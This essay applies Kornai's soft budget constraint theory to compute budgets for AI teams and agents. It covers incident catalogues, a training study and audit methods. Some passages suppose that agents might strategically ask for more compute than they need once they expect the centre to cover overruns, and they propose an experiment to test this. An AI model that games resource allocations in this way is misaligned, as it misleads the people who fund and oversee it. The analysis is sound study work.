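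Limits on employees' AI use spread quickly during the year. By June, AT&T, Meta and Walmart were among the companies restricting use (Constantin, *Tokenminimizing*, 2026). Tesla allows $200 a week and requires approval for more (The American Bazaar, *Tesla limits employee AI spending at $200 per week*, 2026). SemiAnalysis found limits from $250 to around $2,000 a month. By November, Apple was lowering its existing limit (Tilo, *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap*, 2026). Many of these employees now have, for the first time, both a budget and somebody to ask when it runs out, so Kornai's argument applies more closely to them than it did to the employees who overspent in the spring. If managers at Uber or Tesla approve nearly every request and employees know it, the new limits will be soft.

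### Agents that overspend because something broke

Many overruns by agents result from faults. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents between 2023 and April 2026 in which software built around language-model agents ran up unplanned costs. In one, a user of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code lost $235 in four days because the tool kept trying to compress its record of the conversation. The costliest incident left a single user with a bill of about $2,150.

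Khan sorted 110 cases by cause. They include the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which developers acknowledged that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 borderline cases. Retry loops, in which the software repeats a failing step, account for 27 of the 110. In another 22, users could not see properly what they were spending. A further 13 came from the growing body of text that an agent has to reread at each step, and 12 from the lack of an overall spending limit. A second person who sorted the same cases agreed with the first only moderately (0.44 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), so the exact counts deserve little weight.

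None of the eight causes involves an agent making a request because it thought the centre would pay. A retry loop, for example, would run just as long in an organization that had never covered an overrun, and it stops when someone fixes the code or a technical limit cuts it off.

Eleven cases involve agents that delegate work to other agents, and they show how a group can overspend even when each member follows the rules. Suppose $10 remains in a shared budget and two agents each want to make an $8 call. If both check the balance before either has paid, both find enough money, and together they spend $16. Khan reproduced this kind of error in a small program, which overspent in all 30 runs when agents could check the balance at the same time and in none when they had to take turns. An auditor who saw only the bill might suspect the agents of deliberately taking as much as they could.

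The way Khan found the cases limits what we can learn from them about strategy. Khan chose popular open-source projects that either offered a budget setting or had a complaint about costs in the title of a public report, then searched their reports for words such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "budget". Khan therefore claims that such failures recur, but doesn't estimate how common they are. The method would also miss most strategic requests. If an agent asks for twice the compute it needs and somebody approves, the software has worked as intended and nobody files a bug report. The catalogue is good evidence that agents can overspend without expecting to be rescued, but almost no evidence about whether some agents do expect it.

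### Agents trained with a price on overspending

Lamb and colleagues come closer to Kornai's question because they varied the penalty agents received during training for exceeding a budget, then measured how the agents behaved. They used two small Qwen3.5 models, with about 4 and 9 billion parameters. Most tasks came from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps in which an agent carries out a user's request by writing short programs. Each agent had a budget in steps, tokens or calls to the apps, and the text it received at every turn included the total budget and the amount left.

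Before the extra training, the agents made little use of this information. The larger model solved 37 per cent of the tasks within a budget of 36 steps, and the smaller one solved 19 per cent. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within its limit in fewer than half of its attempts.

Lamb and colleagues then trained one group of agents on task success alone. These agents could see their budgets and exceed them without penalty. The paper does not discuss bailouts, but this is the closest its experiment comes to a centre that covers every overrun. The agents solved more tasks than the untrained ones, but they often went over budget and spent roughly the same amount whether the stated budget was small or large.

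Other groups faced a consequence for exceeding their budget. Under the simplest rules, a success within budget earned 1 and a failure within budget earned 0, and the rules differed only in how they rewarded attempts that went over. The table gives the rewards for an attempt that used 50 per cent more than its budget. The last column shows how far each rule fell short, on average, of the best rule at the same budget, measured by the share of tasks solved within budget.

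| Training rule | Success at 150% of budget | Failure at 150% of budget | Average shortfall from the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 1 | 0 | Not ranked |
| No reward beyond the budget | 0 | 0 | 3.33 points |
| Fixed penalty beyond the budget | −1 | −1 | 6.00 points |
| Penalty that grows with the overrun | 0.75 | −0.25 | 14.01 points |
| Attempt ends at the budget | Cannot occur | Cannot occur | 7.56 points |

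If only task success counts, an agent that has nearly used up its budget without finishing should carry on as long as it has any chance of success. Under the fixed penalty, it should stop and accept failure, because the penalty for an overrun is 1 even if it succeeds. Agents trained with this penalty generally kept to their budgets best, but they solved fewer tasks within budget than agents that got no reward for going over. Lamb and colleagues suspect that the penalty made them hesitant near the limit. Under the growing penalty, an overrun of 50 per cent is worthwhile if it adds more than a one-in-four chance of success. The penalty stops growing at 0.5, so a certain success justifies an overrun of any size. The growing penalty did worst, partly because the ranking gives no credit for a success beyond the budget, however valuable.

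The rule with the smallest average shortfall, 2.92 points, combined a growing penalty with a second penalty for any overrun. The second penalty rose when agents exceeded a particular budget too often. This is the reverse of an organization where the centre responds to frequent overruns by raising the budget.

Ending each training attempt at the limit worked less well than letting it continue past the limit without a reward. Agents that are always stopped at the limit never learn what happens after an overrun, and Lamb and colleagues warn that their compliance in training is not evidence that they would stop if nothing forced them to.

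The trained agents stayed closer to their budgets in tests where an overrun carried no penalty, including tests with harder tasks and a different set of simulated tools. They differ most from Kornai's managers in this respect. A manager who had learned thrift under a strict ministry would eventually notice that a new ministry paid for everything, but an agent with no memory of earlier tasks could stay thrifty indefinitely. The agent might stop being thrifty if it gained access to records of those tasks, or if its developers trained it further on attempts that a generous centre had funded.

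These results come from small models of one family in simulated settings, and most comparisons between rules rest on a single training run per rule. No rule produced agents that always kept to their budgets. The agents also had no way to ask for more, so the study can't show whether they would have.

### An experiment with covered overruns

Neither Khan nor Lamb and colleagues test whether an agent requests more after it learns that the centre covers overruns. A fairly cheap experiment could test this by giving many copies of one agent identical tasks. Each copy would have some savings and a budget that covers 100 GPU-hours. It would be instructed to maximise the value of its work plus its remaining savings, because otherwise it would have no reason to respond to the price. It could request more hours before using them, which would also distinguish deliberate requests from extra use caused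 by loops and other faults.

Before starting, each copy would read a randomly assigned record of 20 earlier tasks. In every record, a similar agent asked for extra hours, received them and finished the same share of its work. The records would differ only in who paid for the extra hours. In one group the agent paid for all of them from its savings, in another the centre paid half, and in a third the centre paid nine-tenths.

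It matters that the earlier agent always received the hours, because if the centre had refused them in one group, that group's records would also contain less evidence of what extra compute can achieve. A difference in requests might then reflect that evidence. Adding a group that reads about refusals would be useful, since a hard budget usually means refusal in practice, but it shouldn't replace the group that paid for itself.

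Within each group, compute would cost $6 an hour for half the tasks and $8 for the other half. If the tasks had the same value curve as the earlier GPU example, an agent that calculated perfectly would want the same hours as the unit in that example. Real tasks would give different numbers, but larger requests in the covered groups would still point to the first Kornai effect, and a smaller response to the higher price in those groups would point to the second. The experimenters should report that response both in hours and as a percentage, since the two measures can give different results.

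Another set of copies would read no record, so their requests would show what the agent does from training alone. Halfway through, the centre could tell some of the copies in each group that it will pay for nothing more. An agent that had requested more because it expected the centre to pay should then request less. If it doesn't, it may be following a habit, or it may be giving more weight to the 20 cases it read in which the centre paid than to the announcement. A few actual refusals would help distinguish between these explanations.

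Investment hunger needs its own test, because a ceiling on each task hides it. The experimenters could offer every copy the $6,000 training run from the earlier example, which loses money on average. A copy that pays for its own failures should decline, while a copy whose failures the centre pays for in full should accept this offer and the next one like it.

A hundred copies of an agent that read the same record provide little more information about the effect of coverage than a few do, so each group should include many different records. Language models' training data includes descriptions of budget games, so the agent may only be playing the part of a manager it recognises. To guard against this, the wording should be plain and varied.

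If requests rise with coverage only among agents that read the records, Kornai's mechanism carries over, and a centre should treat its log of past approvals as part of the budget. If requests are high in every group and barely change with the price, the agents are ignoring the cost. A promise never to pay for overruns would then have little effect, and the centre would have to enforce the limit itself or change how it trains and instructs the agents.

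## Testing whether a unit's budget is soft

To judge whether an existing team's budget is soft, a centre needs to know how much help the team has had, how that help arrived, and whether the team plans its work expecting more. The centre can go through the team's records and question its members, but it cannot give copies of the team different histories, as it could with an agent.

### Tracing who paid

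A firm's accounts always balance, even when the firm doesn't pay for what it buys. In *Restrição orçamental «rígida» e «flexível»* (1983), a translation of his 1980 article, Kornai counts the unpaid supplier as an unwilling lender. Compute accounts balance in the same way. If a unit ran 3,000 hours over its budget, somebody gave up those hours or the credits for them, and an auditor can look for whoever did.

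The article gives five conditions that together make a budget constraint perfectly hard. The firm cannot influence the prices at which it buys and sells. It pays its taxes by general rules that it didn't help to write, with no exemptions. The state gives it no grants, it buys nothing on credit, and its owners put in no more money once the firm exists. Kornai knew that no real economy meets all five, and he also described an "almost hard" constraint, under which a bank may lend if it expects the firm to repay from its sales and enforces the contract. Owners may pay for expansion but may not rescue the firm from a temporary shortage of cash.

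Breaking a single condition, or only part of one, can be enough to soften a constraint, so an auditor has to check all five.

| Condition for a hard constraint | How a unit might get round it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Prices that the firm cannot influence | It negotiates a lower internal price, or has its jobs reclassified as a cheaper kind | Price paid per hour, compared with the posted price |
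| Taxes that follow general rules | The centre waives a charge that other units pay, such as a fee for idle chips | Charges due, compared with charges collected |
| No grants | It gets a top-up when its budget runs out | Budget at the start and end of the quarter |
| No credit | It borrows from next quarter, or leaves an internal bill unpaid | Age of each debt |
| No further money from owners | A sponsor or another team lets it use their quota | Who started each job, and whose account paid |

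In their 2003 survey, Kornai, Maskin and Roland use three broader groups: subsidies and tax relief, credit, and indirect help such as protection from imports. A top-up or a waived charge belongs in the first group, and an advance or an unpaid bill is credit. A specially low price and the use of another team's quota are closer to indirect help, and they are easy to miss because the centre hands nothing over. The rescuer may also be someone other than the centre. In *Miękkie ograniczenia budżetowe*, the Polish translation of his 2014 essay, Kornai names large banks, foundations and the International Monetary Fund among those who have rescued organizations in trouble.

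One sum catches most of these routes together. Let *X* be the hours that the unit's work used, whichever account paid for them, *p* the posted price, and *M* what the unit paid out of the budget it had when the quarter began. The help it received is then

*H* = *pX* − *M*.

If the unit later repays an advance, the auditor subtracts the repayment. Dividing *H* by *pX* gives the share of the bill that others have paid. This may differ from the coverage share *c*, which the unit expected when it made its plans.

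The sum leaves out help that comes as a larger budget next time. If a unit overruns by 3,000 hours and the centre adds 3,000 hours to its next budget, *M* rises and *H* falls to zero, although the unit uses as much as before. The auditor should also check whether budgets rise most for the units that overran most. A centre may have good reasons for raising them, since a unit may overrun because its budget was too small, but units will still learn that overrunning can lead to a larger budget.

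The routes need to be added together because closing one often sends the help through another. In the 1990s, several post-socialist governments cut their subsidies to firms and then let the same firms fall behind on their taxes. According to Vahabi, Kornai's 1999 list of ways to soften a constraint included unpaid bills between firms and unpaid wages, as well as subsidies, lenient taxation and bad bank loans. In Russia, firms left both suppliers and employees unpaid, and officials and courts tolerated it. Anyone who measured softness only by the subsidies in the state budget would have overestimated how much firms' budget constraints had hardened.

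When top-ups are banned, help shifts to other routes because the unit still needs compute and the centre still has its reasons for supplying it. An official who can no longer grant 3,000 hours can still approve an advance or ask another team to lend its spare quota. These routes also tend to leave worse records than a top-up, which needs a signature. A bill, for example, can go unpaid simply because nobody chases it.

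### Counting bailouts and chronic overruns

The simplest indicator is how often the centre covers a unit's overruns, and for how many hours. But a count of bailouts can overstate or understate how soft the budget is. A unit that has suffered two hardware faults may have had two bailouts without ever planning on one. Another may have had none because the centre gives it a budget so large that it never runs out. Approval rates can also mislead, because units choose when to ask. Suppose one unit sends 40 requests for extra compute and gets 10 approved, while another sends 4 and gets them all approved. The second may ask only when a machine has failed and it is sure of its case, while the first may ask again after every refusal. The auditor needs to read some of the requests and find out what each unit did when the centre turned it down.

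*Assist or Desist?*, a study of Swedish local governments, examines 23 municipalities that applied for central help and were refused, on the reasoning that a municipality learns from a refusal that its budget is harder than it had thought. A compute log allows the same test if it keeps rejected requests, which many approval systems probably delete or never record. A unit that uses fewer hours after a refusal has taken it seriously, but if its hours stay the same, somebody else is paying for them.

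An auditor could next list every unit that has overrun its budget for four quarters in a row and check how many have since lost staff, projects or funding. If hardly any have, their budgets are probably soft.

Survival is weaker evidence of a soft budget for a unit than for a firm, though. A firm runs a deficit when its costs exceed what customers pay. A unit that sells nothing runs a deficit when it exceeds the budget the centre set, and that budget may have been wrong. For example, a team that answers a growing number of customers' questions can overrun every quarter and still deserve to survive. A single agent usually ends with its task, so survival has to be judged for the project, or for the person who keeps starting new agents for it.

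A more informative test is whether the cause of an overrun shrinks afterwards. Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, applied this test to Chinese state firms, using data from the enterprise reform period. They found that three things contributed significantly to the losses of loss-making firms: employing people who did not work in production, investing in projects with below-average returns, and paying excessive bonuses. They found no evidence that firms cut back on these after losing money.

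A manager who had to live within his revenue would presumably have cut the bonuses first. In a compute log, the equivalents might be chips that a team reserves and leaves idle, experiments that it repeats because nobody saved the results, or large models used for tasks that a small one could do. If these fall after an overrun, the unit has felt some pressure. It probably hasn't if they stay level for several quarters. One quarter is too short to judge, because a team may need that long to change its code. A fall may also come from a project that was going to end anyway.

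### Watching the unit's pace and its response to price

Compute logs record use by the hour, which gives them an advantage over the annual accounts that economists had to use. Suppose a unit has used 80 per cent of its budget with a third of the quarter left. If it believes the budget is hard, it has to slow down, put off some jobs or move them to cheaper models. If it expects a bailout, it can carry on at the same speed. The auditor can compare the unit's weekly compute hours before and after the point when it could see that the budget would run out.

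This test fails if the unit cannot see its balance, because it can't adjust its use to what is left. It can also fail when credits expire at the end of the quarter, because units with credits left have a reason to use more in the last weeks, even when every budget is hard. Deadlines can also push up use. A steady pace is weak evidence unless it holds across several quarters and several units.

A change in the internal price gives a sharper test, because we can calculate how a unit with a hard budget would respond. Compute credits can buy only compute, so a unit that needs more than its budget allows will spend all of its credits. If the centre raises the price by 25 per cent and leaves budgets unchanged, the same credits buy 20 per cent fewer hours. A unit that was already spending all its credits must then cut its use by 20 per cent if its budget is hard, however valuable its work is. If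 it cuts its use by only 3 per cent, someone has given it extra credits or compute.

A weak response is harder to interpret without that arithmetic. The unit may have had enough spare credits to absorb the increase, the centre may have raised budgets along with the price, or the unit's work may allow few substitutes for compute. As the earlier examples showed, even a covered unit can respond strongly if it can use compute in place of nearly everything else. Raising the price for some units a quarter before the others helps, because a new model or a holiday will then affect both groups.

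How a unit responds to a higher price can be as revealing as how many hours it cuts. Like a Hungarian manager, a research team can change how it works or lobby for help. The auditor can check whether, in the month after the price went up, the engineers shortened their jobs or the team leader wrote to the centre about the special importance of the project.

*Determinants and consequences of soft budget constraints* used a 2002 survey of firms in 26 post-socialist economies to identify managers who expected a soft loan, meaning one where the bank could not hold the firm to the agreed sum or repayment date. It reports that these expectations influenced how firms responded to prices. This is some evidence for using the two indicators together, although a survey at one date makes it hard to rule out other differences between the firms as the explanation.

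### Asking what people expect

Since softness depends on what a unit expects, an auditor can test for it by asking the unit's managers. Anderson, Korsun and Murrell (2000), in *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?*, asked the directors of 249 Mongolian firms about their expectations in mid-1996. All the firms had gone through the country's programme for privatizing large enterprises, but the state still owned part of 109 of them.

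Each director imagined that bad market conditions had suddenly cut the firm's revenue, so the firm might have to lay off workers. The director then rated the help he or she expected from national or local government on a scale from 0 to 10. A 0 meant that the government would do nothing, a 5 that it would make up half the lost revenue, and a 10 that it would make up all of it.

| Firms | Expected no help | Average answer, as a share of lost revenue |
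|---|---|---|
| All 249 | 73.1% | 12.2% |
| No state ownership | 80.7% | 7.5% |
| Part owned by local government | 72.4% | 13.3% |
| Part owned by central government | 52.9% | 24.4% |

Anderson and colleagues point out that most of these firms would have had soft budgets to some degree in late 1990. Less than six years later, nearly three-quarters of the directors expected no help. Central ownership made the largest difference to whether a firm expected help. Its estimated effect became larger when they allowed for the possibility that the state had kept shares in the firms likely to need help, which would have made ownership look more important than it was. In one of their models, some central ownership raised the probability that a firm expected help by 0.71.

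Firms partly owned by local governments were much closer to private ones. Local governments had fixed revenues and could not borrow, so a bailout meant giving up something else. The exception was Darhan, an industrial city where local ownership had about as much effect as central ownership did elsewhere. Darhan overspent its planned budget by 54 per cent in 1995. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the central government was softening the city's budget, which let the city be generous to its firms. An auditor of compute budgets should therefore also look one level up, to see whether a department head is sharing out a fixed quota or has a reserve that the centre refills.

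Neither current profits nor the number of employees predicted Mongolian directors' expectations of state aid. A centre that looked for soft budgets only among units currently in trouble would have missed many of the firms that expected help. In the 26-country survey, however, large firms and firms that had recently been in financial distress were more likely to expect a soft loan. That survey asked about bank credit rather than state aid, and banks may well treat large borrowers differently from how ministries treat large employers. Size and recent distress are reasons to look more closely at a unit, but they don't show that its budget is soft.

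In the Mongolian question, Anderson and colleagues blamed the loss on the market and mentioned jobs because they thought directors would not admit to expecting a handout after their own mistakes. This wording probably made the answers more honest, but it means they concern help after bad luck, which is closer to insurance. The question also began with "how likely" but then offered a scale of amounts, so a 5 could come from a director who was certain of half the money or from one who saw an even chance of all of it.

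For compute, it would be better to ask a team leader about two cases, with separate questions about how likely the centre is to help and how much of the shortfall it would cover. In the first case, a hardware fault has used up a third of her budget. In the second, her own forecast was a third too low. If she puts the chance of help at 90 per cent after the fault and 10 per cent after the bad forecast, her budget is fairly hard. If she answers 90 per cent for both, it is soft. She has a reason to play down her expectations if the person asking also sets her budget, so somebody else should ask. An agent can answer too, but its answer may have little to do with how it spends, so its behaviour is a better guide.

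### Whether expected help raises spending

Answers to questions show what people expect, but a centre also wants to know how much that expectation raises spending. It can't measure this just by comparing units that got bailouts with units that didn't, because heavy spending also causes bailouts. Units that got bailouts would tend to have spent more even if no unit had ever counted on help.

Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg (2003), in *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints*, addressed this problem using Sweden's 286 municipalities, which the central government bailed out 1,697 times between 1974 and 1992. They reasoned that a municipality bases its expectations on what it has seen, so they used its own past bailouts and those of other municipalities to predict how likely it was to expect another. They then measured how far its finances varied with the predicted part of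 the expectation, since a municipality's borrowing this year cannot have caused a bailout elsewhere some years ago.

Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, revisited the question using 1,408 discretionary transfers that the government made to municipalities from 1979 to 1992, about one per municipality every three years. He estimated that going from a hard to a soft constraint increases a municipality's debt by more than 20 per cent on average.

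The method assumes that past bailouts affect debt only through what municipalities expect, which could be wrong. A municipality that needed help five years ago may have lasting problems that also make it borrow today. A slump in a region's main industry could cause both a municipality's debt and its neighbours' bailouts. The 20 per cent figure also doesn't carry over to compute, because a municipality has voters and must pay interest on its debt while it waits for help. But the result is good evidence that expecting a bailout changes what organizations spend, and a centre can make a similar comparison. After it covers one team's large overrun, it can check whether requests rise more among teams that heard about it than among teams that didn't.

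The benefits of hardening budgets are more difficult to measure. In 2002, Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell pooled the results of earlier studies of firms in post-socialist countries and found that harder budgets generally went with more restructuring. This fits the Mongolian case, where the average firm shed over 40 per cent of its workforce during the reforms, though much else was changing in Mongolia too. The pooled result also depends on how well the earlier studies measured softness. In their survey, Kornai, Maskin and Roland object to studies that judge softness by one indicator, such as subsidies, because help can shift to a form that the indicator doesn't cover.

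In 1998, Mark Schaffer thought economists were too quick to see soft budgets in post-socialist countries, because they counted things that also happen under hard ones. Firms everywhere pay some bills late, and banks everywhere make some bad loans. He found unpaid taxes more convincing evidence, because the state was knowingly letting failing firms keep money they owed it. The equivalent for a centre is to distinguish a bill that is three weeks late from one it has stopped trying to collect.

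Kornai held that softness can't be measured by a single number, and that units can only be ranked, using several indicators together. One unit has a softer budget than another if it has had more help, responds less to price and expects more help in future. If the indicators disagree, the ranking depends on how they are weighted. He also warned against judging quickly. When Hungary tightened credit and finance for its firms in 1980, he thought it would take two, three or even five years to know whether managers had come to believe in the change. Teams get a new budget every quarter and may learn faster, but probably not within a month.

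### An audit of one team

A fictional speech-recognition team has a budget of 60,000 credits a quarter. The posted price is 2 credits an hour, so the budget buys 30,000 hours. After two quarters of overruns, the centre bans top-ups. In the fourth quarter it raises the price to 2.5 credits for everyone and leaves budgets unchanged. The auditor traces every job the team started, including those run on other accounts.

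| Quarter | Hours used | Full cost in credits | Top-up | Advance | Another team's quota | Unpaid bill | Total help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 | 72,000 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 38,000 | 76,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16,000 |
| 3 | 38,000 | 76,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 37,000 | 92,500 | 0 | 12,500 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 32,500 |

The total shows that the ban on top-ups saved nothing in the third quarter, because the team received the same 16,000 credits as an advance and as hours from another team. The centre renewed the advance when it fell due in the fourth quarter. The centre's own report counts only top-ups, and by that measure the team has stayed within its budget since the ban.

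After the price rise, the speech team cut its use by less than 3 per cent. Three other units that had been spending their whole budgets had to cut their use by 20 per cent. The speech team's bill rose by 16,500 credits and the help it received rose by the same amount, so others paid the whole increase.

In the third quarter the team used about 2,900 hours a week for ten weeks, and its budget would have run out early in the eleventh. It still used 3,000 hours a week from then on. When the auditor asks the team leader how likely future help is, she says 90 per cent after a hardware fault and 80 per cent after a bad forecast of her own.

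The team kept chips reserved but idle for 4,500 hours in the second quarter, 4,400 in the third and 4,600 in the fourth. A team that was short of compute and expected to stay short would have cut its idle time first. The budget may still be too small for the team's work, because the team overran by 8,000 hours in the second quarter and would have overrun by 3,500 even with no idle hours.

The auditor concludes that the team's budget is soft, and softer than those of the three units that cut back. She also finds that the department head approved both advances from a reserve that the centre refilled each time. A stricter rule for the team alone would therefore probably fail, as the ban on top-ups did. The latest advance of 12,500 credits is not due until next quarter. If the centre deducts it and the team runs 5,000 fewer hours as a result, that will be the auditor's first sign in a year that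 the budget can limit what the team does.

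## Finding out why the centre keeps paying

The auditor of the speech-recognition team discovered that its department head had approved both advances, but she did not learn why. He may have judged that a nearly finished model was worth the extra hours. Or he may have promised the model to his own superior and been unwilling to admit that it was late. His motive matters because a remedy that works for one motive can fail for another. If he would rather refuse, and gives in only because approving an advance looks better than refusing one by the time he has to decide, he would benefit from a rule that prevents him from approving advances. If he wants the team to have the compute, he will look for a way round the rule, as he did when the centre banned top-ups.

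### Six motives for a rescue

Kornai, Maskin and Roland give six reasons why a supporting organization might pay. It may hope to recover what it has already invested, feel a parent's responsibility for the organization in trouble, or want a political benefit. Its leaders may fear for their own reputations, or for other organizations that a failure would harm. The last reason is corruption.

The wish to recover an investment can also lead the centre to fund the rest of a half-finished training run. Suppose a team has used 30,000 hours and needs another 10,000. If the centre refuses, it may be left with a model that nobody can use, so it compares the value of the finished model with the cost of the last 10,000 hours alone. This is sound, because refusing would not bring back the first 30,000. But people also continue projects just because they have already spent so much on them, and a centre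 that made this mistake would pay even if the finished model was worth less than the cost of the last 10,000 hours.

Paternalism is a plausible motive when the requesting unit is a group of people. A department head who hired a team may feel that he owes it another chance. Few people would feel this about an agent that will be shut down after its task anyway, though they might feel it about the colleague who runs the agent.

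The reputation motive probably matters in any organization with several layers of management. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that bureaucrats who supervise failing state-owned firms prefer to keep them afloat and gamble on their recovery, because privatizing a firm would mean recognising its loss and their own failure. Suppose that another payment of 1 gives a failing project a 10 per cent chance of returning 4, while stopping now would recover 0.3. The payment returns 0.4 on average, a net loss of 0.6, so paying leaves the organization 0.9 worse off than stopping. But the department head who sponsored the project will take the blame if it stops now, while the payment gives him a one-in-ten chance of escaping blame, and he may have changed jobs by the time the gamble fails.

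Spillovers occur when other units depend on the one in trouble, such as a team that prepares training data for five others. Suppose the centre would gain 0.2 by finishing this team's project and 0.3 by stopping it, but stopping would also delay the other five teams, for a total loss of 0.5. Stopping would then lose 0.2 overall, while finishing would gain 0.2, so the centre is right to keep paying. The team may know this, and it has little reason to make itself easier to replace.

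Corruption is the hardest motive to apply to AI units, because compute credits can't be spent outside the organization. Members of a compute committee might still trade favours by approving each other's overruns.

The six motives apply only if somebody decided to pay. Before looking for a motive, an auditor should rule out neglect, which allowed Amazon's failed author-matching project to continue.

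### A threat that the centre would not carry out

The economist Mark Schaffer modelled one cause of soft budgets in 1989 as a game with two moves. A firm decides how hard to work, and the state then decides whether to rescue it if it makes a loss. After a loss, the state would rather rescue the firm than close it, whatever it said beforehand. The firm foresees this and works less hard.

The state in this game has a commitment problem. It gains by promising never to pay for overruns, because firms would work harder if they believed it. But once an overrun has occurred, the state gains by paying. Maskin and Xu's *Soft Budget Constraint Theories* surveys a family of models built on this idea. In these models each rescue is a sensible decision at the time, made by a centre that is neither stupid nor corrupt. The harm comes from what units do because they expect to be rescued.

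Schaffer's game could describe almost any government and any firm. In a 1999 overview, Maskin noted that it is not meant to explain why planned economies suffered more from soft budgets than market economies did. It also starts with an existing firm, so it does not explain why anyone would fund a bad project in the first place.

### Good and poor projects

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, use one model to explain both the rescue and the original funding. An entrepreneur with no money of her own asks a bank to finance a project. A good project takes one period and a poor one takes two, and each period costs one unit of capital. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has, but the bank knows only what share of projects are good and learns the quality of hers after making the first payment. A poor project earns nothing until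 it is complete, so at the end of the first period the bank must either pay again or abandon the project.

A centre that grants compute can take the bank's place. A grant of 1 stands for 10,000 chip-hours, the budget of one unit in the earlier example. A good project returns 1.8 after the first grant. A poor one returns 1.6, but only after a second grant of 1. If the centre stops a poor project after the first grant, it recovers a stopping value of 0.3, perhaps as cleaned data or code that another team can use. Economists usually call this the liquidation value, and Dewatripont and Maskin set it at zero. The centre counts only what it grants and receives, not any effects on other units.

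The unit gains 0.5 if it finishes its project, because its members learn something and can point to a finished piece of work. If the centre stops the project, the unit loses 0.5 for the effort it has wasted.

| Project | Centre pays | Centre receives | Centre's net result | Unit's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 1.8 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Poor, and the centre stops it | 1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
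| Poor, and the centre pays again | 2 | 1.6 | −0.4 | +0.5 |

A poor project loses the centre 0.4 even if it is completed, so the centre would reject it at the outset if it could tell that it was poor. But by the time the centre finds out, it has already spent the first payment. A second payment of 1 would then bring in 1.6, a gain of 0.6, while stopping would bring in 0.3, so the centre pays again.

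The unit can work this out as well. Let σ, the refinancing probability, be the chance that the centre funds a failing project again instead of stopping it. The unit's expected gain from submitting a poor project is

0.5σ − 0.5(1 − σ) = σ − 0.5.

A unit with a poor project therefore submits it if σ is at least 0.5. Here the centre always does better by paying, so σ is 1 and units submit every poor project, each of which looks like a good one to the centre when submitted.

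Suppose that 60 per cent of the projects that units could propose are good. With soft budgets, units submit all of them, and the centre nets 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.32 per potential project. If units were certain that the centre would never pay twice, they would submit only the good projects, and the centre would net 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per potential project, counting unsubmitted ones as zero. A believable promise to refuse a second payment is therefore worth 0.16 per potential project to the centre. But once a poor project has started, the centre gains 0.3 by breaking that promise.

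The centre still makes money under soft budgets, which helps to explain why it keeps funding projects even though it knows some will be poor. If fewer than a third of projects were good, the centre would lose money on average and would do better to fund none of them. Units with good projects would then lose their compute because of the poor ones. A tool that makes it easy to write a convincing proposal could push a centre towards this outcome if it mainly adds poor projects to the pool.

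The centre has the same commitment problem whenever a poor project returns between 1.3 and 2, not only when it returns 1.6. It pays again because the return exceeds 1.3, which is the second payment plus the stopping value, but it regrets the project because the return is below 2. If the return is below 1.3, the threat to stop is credible without any promise. Dewatripont and Maskin conclude that budgets are normally soft, and that economists should ask what makes a budget hard in the unusual cases where it is.

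### Why other threats and rewards also fail

If the centre can't credibly threaten to stop a project, it might threaten the people who proposed it. Dewatripont and Maskin consider legal penalties, including prison, and observe that such threats are weaker if the entrepreneur is needed to finish the project. Similarly, a company is unlikely to dismiss the only engineers who understand a half-trained model.

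A reward for finishing on time has a different drawback, which is that it reduces the bank's return. In another version of the model, the length of a project depends on how hard the entrepreneur works, which the bank can't observe. The bank could pay her a bonus for finishing in one period, but the loan may then not be worth offering. A believable threat to stop the project would get the same effort without a bonus.

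The centre could also offer to pay units for withdrawing poor projects before they use any compute. In the example, it would have to pay more than 0.5 to avoid a loss of 0.4. Even where the payment is smaller than the loss, Dewatripont and Maskin warn that the offer would reward entrepreneurs for proposing projects so bad that a lender would usually spot them before spending anything.

A centre's skill at rescuing projects makes its threats weaker still. In the model the bank can raise the expected return on a poor project by monitoring it, at a cost that grows with the effort. If *a* is the chance that the project pays off, *R* is what it then pays and ψ(*a*) is the cost of the effort needed to reach that chance, the bank chooses *a* to maximise

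*aR* − ψ(*a*).

The 1.6 in the example is what remains after subtracting this cost. Suppose a poor project would return only 1.2 without the centre's help. A second payment would then gain 0.2, less than the 0.3 from stopping, so the centre would stop and units would know it. If the centre has experts who can repair a failing run and lift the return to 1.6, it will pay. The experts' help improves the outcome of each poor project, but it also encourages units to submit more of them. Maskin and Xu similarly find that in socialist economies, a close administrative relationship between the centre and its firms was intrinsically linked to the renegotiation of the firms' finances. Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy is to split lending between banks that cannot see each other's monitoring, which makes refinancing less attractive.

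A centre that cares about the unit's welfare also has a softer budget constraint. A centre that counts only its own money would stop the poor project that returns 1.2, because it gets 0.2 if it pays and 0.3 if it stops. A centre that gives the unit's gains and losses the same weight as its own would pay, because it values paying at 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and stopping at 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The project still loses 0.3 overall, even counting the unit's gain. This centre is trying to do what is best for everyone, but it considers the unit's interests only after the project has begun, when it can no longer prevent the loss.

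Plentiful compute has a similar effect. The second payment costs the centre 1 only if the 10,000 hours would have earned 1 elsewhere. If other teams would have earned 1.4 with those hours, refinancing loses 0.2 and the centre should stop the project. Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that centralized economies had soft budgets because the centre was too liquid: it always had money to lend and could print more. A centre with idle chips at the end of a quarter is in much the same position. So is one that has a waiting list but values every hour at the posted price, because it overlooks what other teams would have done with the compute.

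### When a refusal does not deter

Refusing to keep paying benefits the centre only by deterring units from submitting poor projects. If units submit them anyway and the centre stops each one, it nets 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.20 per project drawn, less than the 0.32 it would get by paying for everything. A centre that suddenly becomes strict should therefore expect to do worse until its units believe it will refuse.

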